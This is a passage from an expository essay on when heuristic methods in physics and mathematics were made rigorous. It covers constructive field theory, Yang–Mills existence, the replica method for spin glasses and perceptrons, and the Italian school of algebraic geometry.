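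In real time, Feynman's answers come from cancellation between paths on a scale that no ordinary measure can represent. They can still be defined as limits, because Edward Nelson proved in 1964 that, for a wide class of potentials, the integrals over n steps converge to the solution of Schrödinger's equation as n grows. For a single particle, a rigorous version therefore took one year in imaginary time and 16 years in real time.

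### Constructing fields in two, three and four dimensions

A field theory replaces the path by a field φ on the whole of space and imaginary time. The aim is to construct a probability measure

dμ(φ) = Z⁻¹ exp(−2E(φ)) dφ

where E is an energy and Z a normalising constant. Bringmann, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation*, explain that again none of the factors has a meaning by itself, although μ may have one. In 1973 Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader gave conditions under which one can recover a quantum theory in real time from such a measure. Mathematicians could therefore work in imaginary time throughout, and their programme became known as constructive field theory.

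The standard test case is φ⁴ theory, whose energy contains λφ⁴ for some positive constant λ. Nelson constructed it in two dimensions in papers of 1966 and 1973. Let C be the average of φ² when one ignores fluctuations smaller than ε. Renormalisation replaces φ⁴ by

φ⁴ − 6Cφ² + 3C² = (φ² − 3C)² − 6C²

This removes the infinite averages, but the energy can now be as low as −6λC² per unit area. Since C goes to infinity as ε shrinks, the weight of some fields grows enormously. Nelson showed that this is not a problem in two dimensions, because C grows only like ln(1/ε) and fields that come close to the minimum are extremely improbable.

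The construction is harder in three dimensions, because the φ² term needs a further infinite correction and one can no longer obtain the final measure by reweighting the field without interactions. James Glimm, Arthur Jaffe and others completed it between 1968 and the mid-1970s. In 1975 Jean-Pierre Eckmann, Jacques Magnen and Roland Sénéor proved that in two dimensions the physicists' heuristic series, although it diverges, determines the exact theory when summed by a standard method.

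The outcome was different in four dimensions, the case that matters for particle physics. In 2021, Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin took φ⁴ theory on a lattice, where everything is well defined, and proved that every continuum limit obtained by shrinking the lattice spacing is Gaussian. The average of a product of four field values is then a sum of products of averages over pairs, exactly as it is for a field without interactions. Their proof expresses the deviation from this rule through the probability that certain random paths intersect. In four dimensions, these paths intersect too rarely for the interaction to remain in the limit.

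The theorem confirmed what physicists had predicted from heuristic arguments about how the interaction's strength changes with scale. But it undermined another heuristic argument. Renormalisation gives finite answers for four-dimensional φ⁴ theory at every order of the series, which might have suggested that an exact interacting theory lay behind them. The theorem shows that the obvious way to construct such a theory fails, though it does not exclude other ways.

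### Products for particular distributions

Giorgio Parisi and Yong-Shi Wu suggested a different route to these measures in 1981. They introduced an additional time t and let the field follow

∂φ/∂t = −∇E(φ) + ξ

where ξ is random noise, independent at every point and moment. With finitely many variables, the long-run distribution of such a process is proportional to exp(−2E). One can therefore try to solve the equation for a field, prove that it has a single long-run distribution, and define the field theory as that distribution.

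The equation for φ⁴ theory contains −φ³. In two or three dimensions φ is a distribution, so φ³ is one of the products that Schwartz's theorem rules out in general. Martin Hairer's theory of regularity structures, published in 2014, gives φ³ a meaning in this equation. Ordinary calculus approximates a smooth function near a point by a polynomial. Hairer added to the powers of x a short list of random objects made from the noise. One is the solution X of the equation without its cubic term, and others are X² and X³ after subtracting the parts that become infinite. Near any point, the solution φ is a combination of these objects and powers of x, plus a small remainder. Defining φ³ then requires only the products of these objects, which one can calculate using probability theory because each object is an explicit expression in the noise.

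This doesn't contradict Schwartz, because Hairer's product exists only for distributions that have such a description, and it depends on extra information about how the infinities were subtracted. It also requires the interaction to weaken relative to the noise at smaller scales, or the list would never end. For φ⁴ theory, that holds only below four dimensions. In 2013 Hairer had used related ideas to give a direct meaning to the Kardar–Parisi–Zhang equation for growing surfaces, which physicists wrote down in 1986 and which contains the square of a distribution.

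Hairer's theory at first guaranteed that solutions exist only for a short time. For φ⁴ theory in three dimensions, Jean-Christophe Mourrat and Hendrik Weber extended them to all later times in 2017 by using the damping from −φ³. Without noise, this term forces the solution below 1/√(2t) at time t, however large it was at the start.

Yang–Mills theory, which describes the nuclear forces, has no such damping in its force fields. Its energy stays the same under gauge transformations, which change the description of the fields at each point but not the physics. In November 2026 Bringmann and colleagues solved this problem in two dimensions for Yang–Mills theory with a Higgs field, which gives particles mass. They restart the equation at short intervals and adjust the description of the fields each time. They prove that the process runs forever and has a single long-run distribution, which nobody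 had constructed before by any method. Parisi and Wu had wanted to treat this kind of theory with their method, and doing so took 45 years.

### Yang–Mills theory and the mass gap

Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down their theory in 1954. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof that the theory's quantum version exists in four dimensions and has a mass gap, a fixed minimum energy that any disturbance of empty space must have.

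In 1974 Kenneth Wilson defined the theory on a lattice by attaching an element of a symmetry group to each edge and computing the energy from the smallest squares. The lattice theory has no infinities, so the problem is to show that it has a suitable limit as the spacing shrinks. In the 1980s Tadeusz Balaban averaged the fields over larger and larger blocks, proved bounds in three dimensions that do not depend on the spacing, and made progress on four. But Bringmann and colleagues point out that even in two dimensions, nobody knows how the averaged quantities relate to those of the continuum theory.

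OpenAI's models have proved the existence part, partly by building on Balaban's work. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Antipov (2026) explains in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик* that the proof takes the continuum limit of Wilson's lattice for the pure theory, which has force fields but no matter particles, and that Lean has checked it. The proof doesn't show that the infinite-volume limit is unique.

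A committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, examined what the result meant. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can check the proof for such a problem, so the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work it relied on. On 25 November the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material, along with the problems the committee already knew of.

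That first theorem illustrates a difficulty specific to making a method rigorous. Anyone can compare a proof about twin primes with the original conjecture, because both concern the same numbers. But Yang and Mills had not defined their quantum theory mathematically, so experts had to agree on a definition before they could judge a proof that the theory exists. In the blog post *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026), a physicist writes of having expected this to be as much a social problem as a mathematical one.

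The mass gap remains unproved, and Antipov reported on 1 December that nobody had won the prize. Experiments and simulations support the gap, and in 1978 Osterwalder and Erhard Seiler proved that it exists on the lattice when the interaction is strong. But in the continuum limit, the interaction at the scale of the lattice spacing must become weak, and one can't assume that the gap survives. In four dimensions, the lattice version of electromagnetism has a gap when the interaction is strong but not when it is weak, as Alan Guth proved in 1980 and Jürg Fröhlich and Thomas Spencer proved separately in 1982. So a proof for Yang–Mills theory will have to use some feature that electromagnetism lacks.

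Winning the prize may also take more than a valid proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) says that its rules rest on both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026) reports that OpenAI's written material runs to 1,147 pages, and Antipov reports that the experts still do not fully understand the proof.

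### Accuracy and delay

None of this prevented physicists from making accurate predictions. In 2023 a group at Northwestern University measured the electron's magnetic moment to 0.13 parts per trillion. The theoretical value agrees with the measurement to about one part in a trillion, and physicists had to evaluate 12,672 diagrams to calculate a single term of the series behind it. Calculations of the strong nuclear force are less exact because its series is useless at low energies, but in 2008 a lattice simulation gave a proton mass that matched the measured value within the simulation's uncertainty of about 4 percent.

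Such agreement is strong evidence for the approximations but much weaker evidence that an exact theory exists. Many physicists suspect that quantum electrodynamics, like φ⁴ theory in four dimensions, has no interacting continuum limit. If so, its predictions would hardly change, because physics at distances far smaller than experiments can reach affects them almost entirely through a few constants, such as the electron's charge and mass, which physicists measure rather than predict. A heuristic method can therefore be accurate to twelve digits even if its premise, that there is a continuum theory valid at every scale, is false.

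| Method or theory | Proposed | Grounded | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta function in quantum mechanics | 1927 | 1945 | 18 years |
| Path integral for one particle, imaginary time | 1948 | 1949 | 1 year |
| Path integral for one particle, real time | 1948 | 1964 | 16 years |
| Kardar–Parisi–Zhang equation | 1986 | 2013 | 27 years |
| Parisi and Wu's method for Yang–Mills–Higgs theory in two dimensions | 1981 | 2026 | 45 years |
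| Existence of pure Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions | 1954 | 2026 | 72 years |
| Mass gap in four dimensions | 1970s | open | about 50 years so far |

The delay was only one year because Wiener had built the necessary measure 25 years earlier for a different purpose. Path integrals as a whole count as partly formalized, since each field theory has needed its own construction.

The longest delays reflect neglect as well as difficulty. 4gravitons recalls that few people worked on the existence of Yang–Mills theory, because most physicists knew too little mathematics and most mathematicians too little physics. Researchers also saw the problem as too hard and not urgent enough to build a career on, and physicists already had approximations and simulations that worked. OpenAI's models produced their first proof in September 2026 and finished the formal version in October.

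## The replica method in spin glasses and neural networks

In the replica method, physicists calculate with n identical copies of a system and then set n to zero. Nobody has found a theory that explains why this works, as Schwartz's theory did for calculations with the delta function. Mathematicians have still proved many of the method's predictions in other ways, including some about simple neural networks.

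### A crowd split into two groups

Spin glasses are alloys, such as gold with a few percent of iron, in which some pairs of magnetic atoms tend to point the same way and other pairs tend to point in opposite directions. In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a simplified model, now called the SK model, in which every atom interacts with every other. Mourrat (2024), in *An informal introduction to the Parisi formula*, presents it as the problem of splitting N people into two groups. A random number Wᵢⱼ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, measures how well persons i and j get on. If σᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the group that person i joins, the score of a split is

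H(σ) = (1/√N) Σ Wᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ, summed over all pairs i < j

The score rises for each pair of friends placed together and each pair of enemies placed apart. If one person likes two others who dislike each other, no split can suit all three pairs, which physicists call frustration.

The highest score grows in proportion to N, and the problem is to find its value per person when N is large. Physicists treat −H as the energy, so the best split is the ground state. They give every split σ the weight e^{βH(σ)}, where β is the inverse of the temperature, and add up the weights to get the partition function Z. When β is large, the best splits dominate the sum, and log Z/(βN) is close to the highest score per person. They therefore try to calculate F(β), the limit of E[log Z]/N as N grows, where E is the average over W.

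Averaging Z is much easier than averaging log Z. The score of any one split is normal with variance close to N/2, so E[Z] is about 2ᴺe^{β²N/4}. But rare choices of W with very high scores can dominate that average. In 1987 Michael Aizenman, Joel Lebowitz and David Ruelle proved that the logarithm of E[Z] gives the right F when β is below 1. Above 1 it is too large, so one has to average log Z.

### From n copies to none

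The replica calculation begins with the identity

E[log Z] = lim_{n→0} (E[Zⁿ] − 1)/n

which is exact if n runs through the real numbers. Charbonneau (2022), in *From the replica trick to the replica symmetry breaking technique*, traces it to a letter that the mathematician Frigyes Riesz wrote to Hardy in the late 1920s. Physicists found it again around 1970. But they can calculate E[Zⁿ] only when n is a whole number, and getting from there to zero takes five steps.

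1. *Average over W.* For whole n, Zⁿ is a sum over n splits of the same people, which physicists call replicas. The combined score of n given splits is normal, so E[Zⁿ] = c Σ exp((β²N/4) Σₐ,ᵦ Rₐᵦ²), where c does not depend on N. The overlap Rₐᵦ is the average of σᵢσᵢ′ over all people i, where σ is split a and σ′ is split b. It is 1 if the splits are identical and 0 if they agree about half the people. This step is rigorous.
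2. *Let N grow.* One groups the terms by their table Q of overlaps. For a fixed whole n the largest group dominates, so E[Zⁿ] is roughly exp(N·max Gₙ(Q)) for an explicit function Gₙ. That estimate is rigorous too. But the identity requires n to reach zero before N grows, and here N grows first. This exchange of limits has no justification.
3. *Guess the table.* Sherrington and Kirkpatrick assumed that every pair of different replicas has the same overlap q. The replicas are interchangeable, so the guess is natural, but the best table need not share that symmetry. This step has no justification.
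4. *Continue to n = 0.* The symmetric guess gives a formula in which one can put n = 0. But values at whole numbers do not determine a function elsewhere: sin(πn) is zero at every whole number and has slope π at zero. This step has no justification.
5. *Minimise where one had maximised.* There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of replicas, which is a negative number when n is between 0 and 1. Physicists then choose the q that makes the expression smallest. Mourrat remarks that they offer little reason for this except that the alternative gives nonsense.

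Mathematicians can often justify the continuation in n for a system of fixed size, but *Average-case quantum complexity from glassiness* (2025) points out that they can no longer control it after taking the size to infinity. *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) applies the replica method to a learning problem and does not consider the exchange of limits the method's most problematic step. The history of the SK model supports that view.

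The result of the five steps is

F(β) = log 2 + E[log cosh(β√q z)] + (β²/4)(1 − q)²

where z is a standard normal variable and q satisfies q = E[tanh²(β√q z)].

### Less than one configuration

As β grows, this formula puts the highest score at √(2/π) per person, so the ground-state energy is about −0.798 per person. It also gives the entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of splits that contribute appreciably to Z, divided by N. At zero temperature the entropy is −1/(2π), or about −0.16. That would mean e^{−0.16N} splits, which is impossible because it is less than one. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick reported this contradiction in the paper that introduced the model, so the first replica answer was known to be wrong when it was published.

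David Thouless refereed the paper. According to Charbonneau, Thouless first suspected a mistake in the algebra, but others checked it for him and found none. He was getting used to the idea of zero replicas, and in a letter to the physicist Philip Anderson he blamed the assumption that all pairs of replicas are alike. In 1978 he and his student Jairo de Almeida confirmed this by testing how Gₙ responds to small changes in the table. They found that the symmetric table is the right kind of stationary point only when n is above some value between 0 and 1. Anyone who continues the symmetric formula from whole n down to zero passes that value without noticing that the table is no longer the right kind of stationary point.

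De Almeida and Thouless also found where the trouble begins. If an outside magnetic field h pushes everyone towards one group, the symmetric solution is stable as long as

β² E[sech⁴(β√q z + h)] ≤ 1

With no field, this just requires β to be at most 1. The boundary of the stable region is the de Almeida–Thouless line.

Kirkpatrick and Sherrington had meanwhile used a computer to search for good splits and found a ground-state energy of about −0.76. Physicists therefore had two checks on any new answer: the sign of the entropy and the simulated energy.

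### Groups of half a replica

Breaking the symmetry is easy, but there are endless ways to do it. Giorgio Parisi, a particle physicist, came across the problem at the end of 1978 while reading about polymers. He divided the n replicas into groups of m, with one overlap inside groups and a smaller one between them. For whole m, the entropy moved towards zero as m increased, but the energy did not change. Parisi then let m be a fraction between 0 and 1, which brought the energy to about −0.765 and the entropy to −0.01. As he recalled in his *Nobel Lecture* (2023), his paper's referee replied that the approach made no sense but the numbers were reasonable, so the paper could be published.

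Parisi then divided the groups into smaller groups. A second round gives −0.7636, according to *A CLuP algorithm to practically achieve ~0.76 SK–model ground state free energy* (2025). With infinitely many rounds, Parisi estimated −0.7633 with an error of about 0.0001, and the entropy was zero. In the summer of 1979 he asked the mathematician Raoul Bott whether one could define a matrix with no elements, and Bott tried for a few minutes before giving up.

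There are no such matrices in the final formula. With no outside field, it is

F(β) = min over μ of { log 2 + Φ(0, 0) − (β²/2) ∫₀¹ q α(q) dq }

Here μ is a probability distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1, and α(q) is the probability it gives to values up to q. The function Φ solves the equation

∂Φ/∂q = −(β²/2) [∂²Φ/∂x² + α(q)(∂Φ/∂x)²]

with Φ(1, x) = log cosh x. If μ puts all its probability on one value, the formula reduces to the answer from 1975.

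A few years later Parisi worked out what α means. If one draws two splits at random with probabilities proportional to their weights, α(q) is the probability that their overlap, ignoring its sign, is at most q, so the seemingly absurd group size between 0 and 1 was a probability. With four colleagues, Parisi then predicted that the splits are ultrametric, meaning that among any three of them the two smallest overlaps are equal. One can therefore arrange the splits on the branches of a tree, with those on closer branches overlapping more. When Parisi first saw these results, he thought the theory must be wrong.

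### A proof without the replica trick

By the early 1990s simulations agreed with Parisi's formula, but they could not rule out a more complicated answer with almost the same value. Nobody had even proved that E[log Z]/N tends to a limit. Francesco Guerra and Fabio Toninelli proved it in 2002, and Guerra then found a way to compare the SK model with a problem that is easy to solve.

In its simplest version, the easy problem has people who ignore each other, and each person i has a random preference zᵢ for one of the groups. For t between 0 and 1, one gives each split the weight

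exp(β√t H(σ) + β√((1 − t)q) Σ zᵢσᵢ)

and defines φ(t) as the average logarithm of the total weight, divided by N. At t = 1 this is the SK model. At t = 0 the people are independent, and φ(0) = log 2 + E[log cosh(β√q z)]. Integration by parts for normal variables gives the slope in between:

φ′(t) = (β²/4)(1 − q)² − (β²/4) E⟨(R − q)²⟩

where R is the overlap of two splits drawn with these weights and the angle brackets average over the draws. The last term can only lower the slope. Dropping it therefore proves that φ(1) is at most φ(0) + (β²/4)(1 − q)², which is Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's formula. So their answer is a rigorous upper bound for every q and every N, and 0.798 is a true ceiling on the score per person for large N. It is exact only if R is nearly always close to q.

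Guerra replaced the simple preferences with a tree of random terms whose branching follows μ, and so proved an upper bound for every μ. The smallest of these bounds is the best, which explains the puzzling minimum in Parisi's formula.

Michel Talagrand proved the matching lower bound in a 2006 paper by showing that for the best μ the discarded terms vanish as N grows. This made the formula a theorem 27 years after it was proposed. Chatterjee (2026) outlines the argument in *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses*. Talagrand studied several copies of the system, forcing their overlaps to stay close to prescribed values, and compared a system of N people with one of N − 1.

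Dmitry Panchenko proved ultrametricity in 2013, starting from identities that Stefano Ghirlanda and Guerra had found in 1998. The identities hold after one adds to the scores a random term too small to change F. Suppose one has drawn s splits and draws another. The identities imply that, with probability 1/s, the new split's overlap with the first behaves like a fresh draw from the overall distribution of overlaps, and otherwise like a copy of one of the s − 1 overlaps that the first split already has. Panchenko showed that only an ultrametric arrangement can satisfy the identities. From ultrametricity he obtained a second proof of Parisi's formula, one that is closer to the physicists' picture and covers more models.

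These proofs still use the word "replica", but it now means an independent sample, and the number of samples is always whole. Parisi said in the published lecture that nobody could turn the original approach into a proof, and he suspected that some deep theorems were missing. Mathematicians have therefore proved the conclusion without justifying the original method. No general theorem gives the conditions under which a replica calculation is correct, so each new prediction needs its own proof.

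Work on the de Almeida–Thouless line shows why that matters. Toninelli proved in 2002 that the symmetric formula fails beyond the line in the SK model. *Replica symmetry up to the de Almeida-Thouless line in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (2026) proved in April 2026 that the formula holds everywhere up to the line, with language models suggesting some of the arguments. Together, these results confirmed the prediction de Almeida and Thouless had made 48 years earlier. *A quantitative replica-symmetric bound for Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model* (2026) gave a quantitative bound for the same region in August. But Mourrat and Schertzer (2026), in *On the local nature of the de Almeida-Thouless line*, proved that a generalised version of the criterion fails in some models where more than two spins interact at once. The criterion tests only small changes to the symmetric solution, so it can miss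 a better solution far away.

All of this concerns models in which every component interacts with every other. Atoms in a real alloy interact mostly with their neighbours, and Chatterjee notes that physicists still have several competing accounts of how such materials behave at low temperature.

### Assignments and logic puzzles

Physicists soon applied replicas to problems unrelated to magnets. Suppose N workers must each take a different one of N jobs, and the cost of each pairing is an independent random number, exponentially distributed with mean 1. In 1985 Marc Mézard and Parisi used the symmetric version of the method to predict that the lowest total cost tends to π²/6, about 1.645, as N grows. David Aldous proved this in 2001 by studying an infinite random tree that resembles the problem as seen from a single worker. Parisi had also guessed in 1998 that the average lowest cost for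 any N is exactly 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/N², and two teams proved this in 2003.

Random satisfiability problems are harder. There are N true-or-false variables and αN conditions, each forbidding one combination of values for k variables chosen at random. The average number of solutions is 2ᴺ(1 − 2⁻ᵏ)^{αN}, and for k = 3 it falls below one at α = 5.19. A typical problem stops having solutions at a smaller α, because rare problems with enormous numbers of solutions inflate the average, just as they inflated E[Z]. In the early 2000s physicists used the cavity method to predict a threshold of about 4.27 for k = 3 and to give a formula for every k. The method adds one variable at a time and reaches the same answers as Parisi's symmetry breaking without setting n to zero. Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun proved the formula for all sufficiently large k, but not for k = 3. They circulated the proof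 in 2014, and the 388-page paper appeared in 2022.

### How much a perceptron can store

The binary perceptron, also called the Ising perceptron, is a model of a one-layer neural network with N weights, each +1 or −1. It stores a pattern of N random numbers if their weighted sum is not negative. Its capacity is the largest number of random patterns that a single choice of weights can store at once, divided by N.

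Each pattern rules out half of the 2ᴺ possible choices, so M patterns leave 2^{N−M} on average, and the capacity cannot exceed 1. Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida's symmetric replica calculation of 1988 gave an impossible value of 4/π, or 1.27. In 1989 Werner Krauth and Mézard placed the capacity at 0.833, the point where the entropy in that calculation reaches zero. Their method relied on the same sign of failure, negative entropy, that had exposed the 1975 error.

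For a long time mathematicians could prove little more than that the capacity lies strictly between 0 and 1. *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (Altschuler and Tikhomirov, 2024) lowered the upper bound from 0.9963 to 0.847, using an argument that Krauth and Mézard had outlined. The usual technique of averaging the number of solutions and the square of that number fails here because the solutions cluster around a centre that depends on the patterns, and rare positions of that centre dominate both averages.

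Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, fixed this by first running an algorithm to locate the centre approximately, then counting only solutions in a suitable position relative to it. The algorithm comes from equations that Thouless, Anderson and Richard Palmer had proposed heuristically for the SK model in 1977. Ding and Sun's proof that the capacity is at least 0.833 depended on an unproved condition, that an explicit function of one variable has its maximum at zero. An upper bound has to account for every solution, so Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, compared the real problem with one in which the centre is fixed first and the patterns are drawn to match it. This reduced the upper bound to the condition that an explicit function of two variables is never positive. Numerical plots suggested that both conditions held, but they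 were not proofs, because ordinary computer arithmetic involves rounding errors.

Shmalo verified both conditions in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* in July 2026, 37 years after the prediction. He used interval arithmetic, in which the computer replaces each number with a range certain to contain it. Huang's function is defined on an infinite plane, so Shmalo changed coordinates to fit the plane into a bounded region and checked that region in more than 3,000 cells. No such check works close to the function's maximum, where it equals zero, so he proved that an upper bound on the function curves downwards along every line from that point. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex, did most of the work, including the change of coordinates. An early version of the program had a wrong sign in one formula and an error bound that was too narrow. Separate numerical checks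 found both errors. Interval arithmetic could not detect them because it guarantees only the arithmetic, not the formulas.

### Networks that learn

A perceptron's capacity depends only on whether suitable weights exist. Other replica predictions describe the weights that best fit a set of data and how well those weights predict new data. Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025) proved a large family of these predictions in *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*. They considered models with a single layer of d weights and a number of examples proportional to d, where the error may have many local minima. A theorem about random variables gives a lower bound on the smallest possible error, and a message-passing algorithm finds weights that reach this bound. The proof needs some regularity conditions and a counterpart of de Almeida and Thouless's stability condition.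 Physicists had expected the symmetric formula to hold where this stability condition is met. The results cover a range of error functions, including those that statisticians use to limit the influence of corrupted data.

In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) studied how many facts a network can store, such as which country each city is in. A random list of d numbers represents each city and country, and a d × d matrix turns a city's list into a new one. The network recalls the fact if the new list matches the right country's list better than any other country's. All the cities share the same possible answers, which makes the conditions for recalling different facts too strongly correlated for the replica method. Giorlandino and colleagues therefore gave each city its own independent set of possible answers, another use of the presumption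 of independence. For this altered problem, the replica method predicts that the network can store up to p facts, where p log p = d²/2.

Giorlandino and colleagues then proved the prediction for the altered problem, and Barnfield and colleagues proved the same limit for the original one, so presuming independence had not changed the answer. For d = 1,000, the formula gives about 46,500 facts for a million weights. But convergence is slow, and networks in the simulations stored more than the formula predicts. Giorlandino and colleagues also studied networks with two linear layers and a narrower layer between them. They proved that these networks can reach the predicted capacity in the original problem, but did not prove that they cannot exceed it.

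Replica predictions are most reliable when the error function is convex, so that it has no local minima apart from the global one. *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise i.i.d. Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) assumes replica symmetry for such a problem without proof, because its authors know of no convex problem of this type where the assumption gave a wrong prediction. This record may overstate the method's reliability, since researchers usually compare a replica formula with simulations before they publish it.

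Proofs become scarcer as the models get closer to deep learning. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) treats a hidden layer whose width grows with the size of the input. It also assumes that the outputs of the replicated networks are jointly normal, which simulations support but nobody has derived for this model. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) extends replica calculations to networks with two or more hidden layers, but suggests a possible route to a proof only for networks with one.

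Even the networks with several hidden layers differ greatly from a trained language model. The theorems assume random inputs with little or no structure and a size that tends to infinity. Most of them describe the best possible weights, which training does not necessarily find. They also describe what is typical for randomly drawn data, much as ARC's estimates for random networks average over the weights. A developer who wants to rule out a rare failure has one particular network, whose weights reflect the structure of its training data. A prediction about typical networks need not hold for it.

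## The Italian school of algebraic geometry and the mirror symmetry curve counts

Physicists who used the replica method knew they had no proof and tested their answers against simulations. The Italian school of algebraic geometry presented comparably informal arguments as proofs. Algebraic geometry studies the curves, surfaces and higher-dimensional spaces defined by polynomial equations. Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi led the school from about 1890 until the 1940s. Many of its theorems were true, but eventually other mathematicians could not tell which. In 1991 physicists applied a far less rigorous method to the same field, and mathematicians proved its best-known prediction within about six years.

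### Arguments from general position

Nineteenth-century geometers, from whom the Italians learned, often solved counting problems by moving the given objects into a special position. To find how many straight lines in space meet four given lines, they moved the given lines until the first two crossed at a point P and the last two at a point Q. A line that meets both of the first two then either passes through P or lies in the plane that contains them, and likewise for the last two and Q. Only two lines satisfy both conditions: the line through P and Q, and the line where the two planes meet. The geometers concluded that the answer is also 2 for lines in general position, meaning lines with no special relation to one another.

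*The Historical Development of Algebraic Geometry* (Dieudonné, 2018) recounts how Severi justified such counts in 1912. In Henri Poincaré's topology, two shapes have an intersection number that stays the same when the shapes move continuously. Severi argued that algebraic geometers had already been calculating this number.

Assuming general position can still give a wrong answer. In 1848 Jakob Steiner counted the conics (curves such as ellipses and hyperbolas) that touch five given conics. A conic's equation has six coefficients, of which only the ratios matter, so conics form a five-dimensional space. If a conic touches a given conic, its coefficients satisfy an equation of degree 6. Five unrelated equations of degree 6 have 6⁵ = 7,776 common solutions, which was Steiner's answer. But a straight line counted twice also has the equation of a conic, and each of the infinitely many such double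 lines satisfies all five equations. Michel Chasles found the correct number, 3,264, in 1864. Steiner's assumption resembles the presumption of independence, and it failed because he overlooked this connection between the equations.

The Italians had a way to catch such mistakes. According to *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (2022), they studied surfaces much as experimental scientists study nature, testing a suspected property on newly constructed examples and looking for a proof only if the property held.

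### What survived

The Italian school's classification of surfaces into broad classes held up when Kunihiko Kodaira and Igor Shafarevich's group reworked it in the 1950s and 1960s. In *Re: Errors in Mathematics*, the geometer David Mumford (1994) called Castelnuovo totally rigorous and said he knew of nothing false that Enriques had published. Enriques did admit that some of his proofs did not cover every case.

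The school's Fundamental Theorem was true too, but its members never proved it with their own methods. Two curves on a surface are linearly equivalent if some ratio of polynomials is zero exactly on one and infinite exactly on the other. On certain surfaces, a curve can move continuously into curves that are not linearly equivalent to it. Under the theorem, the number of independent ways to do this equals the surface's irregularity, which geometers could already calculate by other means.

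*Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2023) traces the attempts to prove the theorem. Enriques published a proof in 1904 and Severi another in 1905. Other mathematicians accepted them until 1921, when Severi noticed that both relied on the same unjustified assumption. Poincaré had proved the theorem in 1910 using calculus, but the Italians wanted a proof from within algebraic geometry. Beniamino Segre published a faulty one in 1938, and Enriques and Severi each published another in 1942.

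Mumford (2011) explains in *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest* that Enriques had nevertheless found the right idea. Enriques imagined a curve infinitely close to a given one and repeated the small step between them, expecting n steps to give a movement accurate to order n. He had no definition of "infinitely close". Alexander Grothendieck later supplied one, using quantities t that are not zero but satisfy t² = 0. If s is the sum of n such quantities, one for each step, then s² is 2 times the sum of the products of pairs, s³ is 6 times the sum of the products of triples, and so on up to sⁿ, which is n! times the product of all n quantities, while sⁿ⁺¹ is zero. So if one can divide by n!, the n steps combine into a single movement of order n.

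Some number systems do not allow this. In arithmetic modulo 5, for example, 5! is zero, and in systems of this kind the Fundamental Theorem fails for some surfaces. A correct algebraic proof must therefore use some fact that is false in these systems. Enriques's argument used such a fact without his knowing it. Grothendieck's theory led to the first algebraic proof around 1960.

### Severi's claim about points on a surface

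In 1934 Severi made a false assumption about zero-cycles, which are finite collections of points with whole-number multiplicities, such as P + Q − 2R. If no multiplicity is negative, a zero-cycle is a set of m points, with repeats allowed. On a surface each point has two coordinates, so the sets of m points form a space of 2m complex dimensions. Two of these sets are rationally equivalent if an algebraic movement turns the first into the second, perhaps after the same extra points are added to both. The movement depends on a single parameter λ, which ranges over the complex numbers and infinity.

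For points on a curve, the corresponding classes are very large. A curve has a fixed number g, its genus, and the sets equivalent to a given set of m points fill at least m − g of the m available dimensions. Severi thought it almost evident that each surface similarly has a fixed number n such that the sets equivalent to any given set of m points fill at least 2m − n dimensions, however large m is.

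Mumford (1969), in *Rational equivalence of 0-cycles on surfaces*, proved that this is false for every surface that has a non-zero 2-form ω without poles. Such a form assigns a number to any two directions at a point, as a signed area does. All smooth surfaces of degree 4 or more in three-dimensional space have one. If m points move together, in directions u₁, ..., uₘ or in directions v₁, ..., vₘ, one can add up the values:

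Ω(u, v) = ω(u₁, v₁) + ... + ω(uₘ, vₘ)

The refutation has two steps.

1. *Ω is zero on any family of equivalent sets.* A copy of the λ-line joins each set in the family, after adding extra points, to one fixed set. This line has no non-zero differential forms without poles of its own, so Ω must take the same value at both ends. At the fixed end nothing moves, apart from the extra points, which contribute equally to both ends and cancel. So Ω is zero at the other end too.
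2. *Ω can be zero on at most m dimensions.* If the m points are distinct and ω is not zero at any of them, every direction u has some v for which Ω(u, v) is not zero. By linear algebra, such a form on a space of 2m dimensions cannot vanish on a subspace of more than m.

The sets equivalent to a typical set of m points therefore fill at most m dimensions. Severi needed at least 2m − n, which is more than m when m is larger than n.

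Severi had invented the method of proof, and Mumford remarked that here "the technique of the Italians was superior to their vaunted intuition". But the mistake had lasted 34 years, and Mumford found it hard to tell which of Severi's other results depended on it. Severi's definition of equivalence was so unclear that mathematicians argued about it at the 1954 International Congress of Mathematicians. *On the Infinitesimal Theory of Chow Groups* (2014) credits Mumford's theorem with helping to complete the collapse of the intuitive approach.

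### Lost checks and new foundations

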